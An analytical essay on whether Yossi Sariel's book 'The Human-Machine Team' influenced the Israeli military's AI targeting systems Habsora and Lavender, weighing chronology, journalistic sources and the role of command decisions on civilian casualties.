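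Alternatively, removing the approval bottleneck may have made the departure likely. The best evidence for this concerns Lavender. Before the war, an officer who wanted to attack a person at home had to confirm that the target was a senior operative, find his address and find out when he was home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen commanders. According to Abraham's sources, the army then made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, which produced far more cases than staff could investigate by hand.

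About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that 90 per cent were right. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. In the book's terms, testing the model had replaced approving each target, and Y.S.'s case study does not rule that out. A senior officer said that superiors "really shouted at us" for more targets, and that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower ratings. Under that pressure, the extra speed led to more strikes rather than greater care with each one.

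It is less certain that the same thing happened with Habsora. RUSI says the reported hurried reviews probably resulted from a mix of fatigue, pressure for quantity and automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Sharma draws on the political theorist Elke Schwarz to argue that people who work with such systems at speed are more likely to act than to hold back. Both arguments apply to any system of this kind, so they give a reason to expect haste but don't show how much there was.

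IEMed argues more specifically that the number of targets struck suggests humans were not meaningfully in control of every stage. The number is weaker evidence than it looks, because 54 people working eight-hour shifts could review 430 targets a day at an hour each, and the division has hundreds of people.

The two explanations are compatible. The policy of bombing junior operatives' homes came first, and the software let the army carry it out far more often than slow approval would have allowed. Y.S. did not propose the policy, but he treated slow approval as a defect and offered nothing to replace the protection it gave.

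### What similar wording cannot establish

Even a perfect match would not show that anyone built Habsora from the book. Y.S., Kochavi and the software's developers worked for the same military and faced the same shortage of targets, so they could have arrived at similar ideas independently. The two would also resemble each other if the book described existing work in general terms.

The book and Habsora may also share older ideas. One of +972 Magazine's sources called the drive to generate targets automatically a realisation of the Dahiya Doctrine, an Israeli approach that grew out of the 2006 war in Lebanon. The doctrine calls for disproportionate force against civilian and government infrastructure, so that the population will press an armed group to stop fighting. Y.S. also starts from the disappointments of 2006 and wants to force an early end to a war, but he would target the enemy's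 fighters and weapons.

Much of the technical similarity is common to machine learning systems. Collecting data, training a model on known cases and testing it on new ones are standard steps, as Y.S.'s own comparison with Facebook suggests. Sharma finds several of these steps in Lavender, but spam filters use them too. The green light for emptier buildings is a more distinctive parallel, since few programs need one. But the law of war already requires armies to weigh expected harm to civilians against military gain, so the IDF had a reason to build such a tool whether or not anyone there had read the book's discussion of targets in context.

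## Evidence on whether the book or its author shaped Habsora

The likeness between *The Human-Machine Team* and Habsora has three possible explanations. The book may have given the IDF the idea for the software. Its author, Yossi Sariel, may have helped to build or expand the software, whether or not its developers read his book. Or the book and the software may both have drawn on ideas that were already common in the IDF. Dates do much to settle whether the book gave the IDF the idea, but the evidence about Sariel's role comes mainly from former officers who spoke to journalists.

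### What came first

The IDF was already using AI to produce targets when the book went on sale.

| Date | Targeting in the IDF | Sariel |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Military intelligence under Kochavi begins to use big data | |
| 2015 | | Intelligence officer of Central Command |
| 2019 | Founding of the Targets Administrative Division, in March | Year of study in Washington, where he writes the book |
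| 2020 | Innovation award for Habsora | Kochavi picks him in the summer to lead Unit 8200 |
| February 2021 | | Takes command |
| May 2021 | AI-assisted target production in the 11-day Gaza war | Book goes on sale |

Kochavi gave the March 2019 date in the 2022 speech that JNS covered. In the interview that The Jewish Press quotes, he said the division was founded three years before June 2023, which would make it 2020. The earlier date is probably right, because The Jerusalem Post (2023), after a briefing at the division's headquarters, also traced the changes there to 2019. Either way, the division existed before Sariel took command and before his book went on sale.

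The published book therefore cannot be the origin of the division. A draft is harder to rule out, since Sariel may have shared his ideas with colleagues long before publication. But the newest sources in his notes date from February 2019, only a month before the division was founded, and an army is unlikely to plan and staff such a unit in a month. His call in the book for new units to produce targets from big data may have described a plan he already knew about.

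The dates for Habsora are vaguer. Brumfiel found that one of the earliest mentions of it was a top innovation award it won in 2020. It had probably been in development for some time by then, so work on it may well have begun before Sariel finished writing.

The IDF says Unit 8200 built Habsora, in posts on its website that Brumfiel cites. *The AI game changer*, Ahronheim's account of a visit to an IDF technology unit in July 2021, also credits programs by Unit 8200 soldiers with finding hundreds of targets during the May war. The unit's role matters because Sariel later commanded it, but Habsora won its award under his predecessor.

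The May 2021 war began about ten weeks after Sariel took over, too soon for him to have created what the IDF used in it. According to Ahronheim, the IDF had spent the years before the war building a platform that held all its data on armed groups in Gaza, and had collected thousands of targets there over the previous two years.

Sariel could still have contributed to Habsora in an earlier post, or contributed heavily after the 2021 war. By October 2023 he had commanded the unit for more than two and a half years, long enough to change Habsora a great deal.

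### Sariel's own part

Sariel joined military intelligence in 1997 and served in Unit 8200 early in his career. He was later the intelligence officer of the division that guards the border with Lebanon. He headed military intelligence's operational division, in addition to his research and Central Command posts.

Sariel's best-documented work before 2021 concerned the West Bank. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an investigation from August 2025, describes his response to the knife and car attacks of 2015. An officer who served under him summed it up as "tracking everyone, all the time". Sariel then spent several years running a big, well-funded project that widened the surveillance of Palestinians and connected separate intelligence databases. His author biography at the bookseller Managementboek says he won the Israel Defense Prize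 for an AI-based anti-terrorism project. So when he wrote the book, he had practical experience of using such systems to look for attackers rather than for buildings to bomb.

The most direct claim about Habsora is that Sariel "championed development of the Gospel". It appears in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished. The article gives no source for the claim, and "championed" could mean that he started the project, found money for it or argued for it in meetings.

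The surrounding details have clearer sourcing. Two people told the Post that intelligence leaders, "led by Sariel", believed machine learning could greatly speed up the slow work of filling the target bank. Three people said that under Sariel and other leaders, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders who seemed resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. A professor who knew Sariel in Washington recalled that he thought AI was moving faster than anybody realised and wanted to "get everybody on board". According to the article, he returned to Israel full of plans to put his ideas into practice.

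Dwoskin also reports evidence that the change began before Y.S. took command. Five former military leaders said the unit had by then been experimenting with data science for more than seven years. By October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier, and Y.S. had been in charge for only the last quarter of that decade.

The article's chronology is too imprecise to show exactly what Sariel started. It dates the unit's overhaul under him from 2020, although he took command in 2021, and it places the May 2021 war in June. It also says that he championed reorganising a newly created targets centre on Nevatim air base into "AI factories", but gives no date. If that centre is the division founded in 2019, he was in Washington for much or all of that year. He could have supported the plan before he left or reorganised the centre after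 he came back.

Some of the Post's sources also disliked what Sariel did to the unit. Two former senior commanders blamed the focus on AI for helping Hamas surprise Israel, so they had a reason to exaggerate his responsibility for that focus, though less reason to exaggerate his role in Habsora in particular. Sariel declined to comment.

There is better evidence that Sariel carried out another idea from the book, that intelligence agencies needed to "migrate to the cloud". In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate area on the company's cloud platform. +972 Magazine reported that this let the unit store the calls of millions of Palestinians, up from tens of thousands of suspects. The reporting draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources, one of whom said that Sariel "sold it internally" and got a huge budget that way. Microsoft says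 the meeting was about cybersecurity and that it knew of no such surveillance. The IDF denies that Microsoft stores or processes its data.

Three intelligence sources said officers had used the stored calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza, but the investigation does not connect the calls with Habsora. It does give good evidence of Sariel's influence on the call storage: a dated meeting, internal documents and colleagues who remember him asking for the money. Nothing as specific has come out about his work on Habsora.

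The cuts to Arabic specialists also resemble a prediction in the book. In the review that Grunberg quotes, Harel notes that the book expected computers to make 80 per cent of the listeners in intelligence organisations unnecessary within five years. In both cases Sariel himself connects the book to the unit, and he could act on his own ideas whether or not anyone else read them.

Y.S. resigned in 2024, and the IDF decided to dismiss him from reserve duty in November 2025. Both events concerned the failures of 7 October 2023 and are not evidence about Habsora.

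### Ideas the IDF already had

Kochavi had been working on much the same programme for a decade. As head of military intelligence in 2010, he introduced the use of big data and data mining, according to The Jerusalem Post. In *No Man in the Machine*, Oren (2021) credits him and his successors with breaking down barriers within military intelligence and between it and the combat forces. The commands facing Lebanon and Gaza set up what Oren calls "target factories", which match thousands of potential targets with the aircraft, tanks, artillery or missile boats best suited to hit them. The IDF was already trying to close the gap that Sariel's book describes between the "intelligence factory" and the "fire factory".

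Kochavi also chose Sariel to command Unit 8200. A chief of staff who already wanted AI-made targets may have promoted an officer who agreed with him. That would explain why the two men sounded alike even if neither took the idea from the other.

The shortage of targets also predated the book. The Jerusalem Post reports that for about a decade the IDF had entered each Gaza conflict with a target bank built in peacetime, and hit the best targets in the first days while Hamas moved its people and weapons. Noah Sylvia told Arab News, in *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*, that after the air force ran out of targets in 2014 and 2021, the IDF built a database of tens of thousands for the next war.

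Ahronheim quotes a senior officer who gave a more favourable account of 2021. He said a new centre had produced hundreds of targets during the fighting, so the military could carry on for as long as it needed "with more and more new targets". This is hard to reconcile with Sylvia's statement, unless the new targets came too slowly or had little value. Either way, refilling the target bank during a war was an official aim by the month the book came out.

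Words like "factory" and "machine" are too common to show who borrowed from whom. "Super-cognition", the book's other name for the human-machine team, is more distinctive. Two months after the book was published, Ahronheim wrote that the military believed it had gathered targets quickly in the May war "using super-cognition". She may have got the term from Sariel's circle, since his unit had written the programs, or Sariel may have taken it from existing IDF usage. Either way, the term is evidence of how officers talked about the war, not of how programmers designed Habsora.

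*The IDF's Cult of Technology*, a 2024 essay in American Affairs, makes the fullest argument that the book and Habsora had a common origin, calling Sariel "more a symptom than a cause". It quotes a 2018 article in which Herzi Halevi, then head of military intelligence and later chief of staff during the Gaza war, predicted that "digital superiority" would decide wars. By 2017, the former intelligence officer Michael Milstein was already complaining that big data was replacing deep knowledge of the enemy. Unit 8200 had brought in translation software in 2014, so even the move away from Arabic specialists had begun before Sariel took charge.

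The essay fiercely attacks the book and is mainly about why Israel missed the signs of 7 October. It makes a good case that the IDF's faith in technology was widespread, but has much less on how the IDF came to automate targeting. A commander can also be both a symptom of that faith and a cause of it. According to Dwoskin, former commanders met to share worries about a "religious attitude toward AI" under Sariel, which they would hardly have done if he had only continued what everyone was already doing.

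A specialist had also published Sariel's ideas before the war. Siman-Tov (2022), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection*, presented Unit 8200 as the leader of the IDF's transformation and summarised its commander's views. The summary repeats, almost word for word, a passage on why machines need people that Harel quotes from the book, and concludes that machines will not take over intelligence decisions in the foreseeable future. By April 2022, a specialist was therefore presenting the book's main idea as the commander's own view, at least about collecting intelligence.

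Insiders later gave a different account. One former military leader told the Post, "The man was replaced by the machine." If that is right, Sariel's own unit departed from the partnership in his book under his command, and the book is a poor guide even to what he did.

### Software and targeting policy

Commanders, not programmers, decided how many civilian deaths to accept, whether to strike power targets and whether to bomb junior fighters at home. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the figure in the recent war at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, and The New York Times reported 20. An army can raise that number with an order, without new software. In his report on Lavender, Abraham treats the "permissive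 policy for casualties" as a separate factor from the AI system.

The upper limit is still in dispute. *The Technology at the Centre of the Naza Storm, and the Baseless Claim in the Film* (Ben Kimon, 2026), a Hebrew report for ynet, covers a film whose title is the Israeli military's abbreviation for collateral damage. A clip from the film includes the allegation that the IDF approved strikes in which it expected hundreds of deaths. The IDF firmly rejects this. The dispute is about what commanders approved, so evidence about Habsora's design would not resolve it.

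The start of the war also does not appear to have followed a plan from a book. Ynetnews reported that the war's scale caught the targets division off guard. Military intelligence had never simulated a full war against Hamas or carried out operations of that size in Gaza, even in drills.

But the software affected which policies were practical. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that the speed of target production helped Israel to kill more Palestinians than ever before. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the target bank ran low after the first bombardment, and that Habsora refilled it quickly enough for the campaign to continue without a break. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, blamed the death toll on the combination of a lower threshold for civilian deaths, faster targeting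 and doubtful accuracy.

The Jerusalem Post had described the mechanism favourably before the war. The division used to reserve its deepest searches for senior commanders, because nobody would spend days on a vague report that placed a junior fighter near a small "green and orange wall". AI let staff search for junior fighters too. The paper noted that this could lead to more errors or lower standards, but understood that the IDF thought its standards were higher than ever. When commanders later decided that junior fighters' homes were worth bombing, they already had an organisation that could find those fighters.

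The briefing also shows how much still depended on people. AI had cut the time needed to "incriminate" a new target from 24 hours to three minutes, a 480-fold speedup, yet the division's output had risen only tenfold. Something else must have been limiting output, and approval is an obvious candidate. Commanders who wanted many more targets could therefore get them by shortening the checks, which is a policy decision even though the software made it tempting.

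Air forces bombed cities heavily long before they had computers. But without software, it would have been much harder to prepare a separate file, with a stated military purpose, for each of thousands of buildings. Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If he is right, the faster target production that Sariel wanted made the bombing easier to justify as well as easier to sustain. Commanders could use it that way whether or not Sariel intended either effect.
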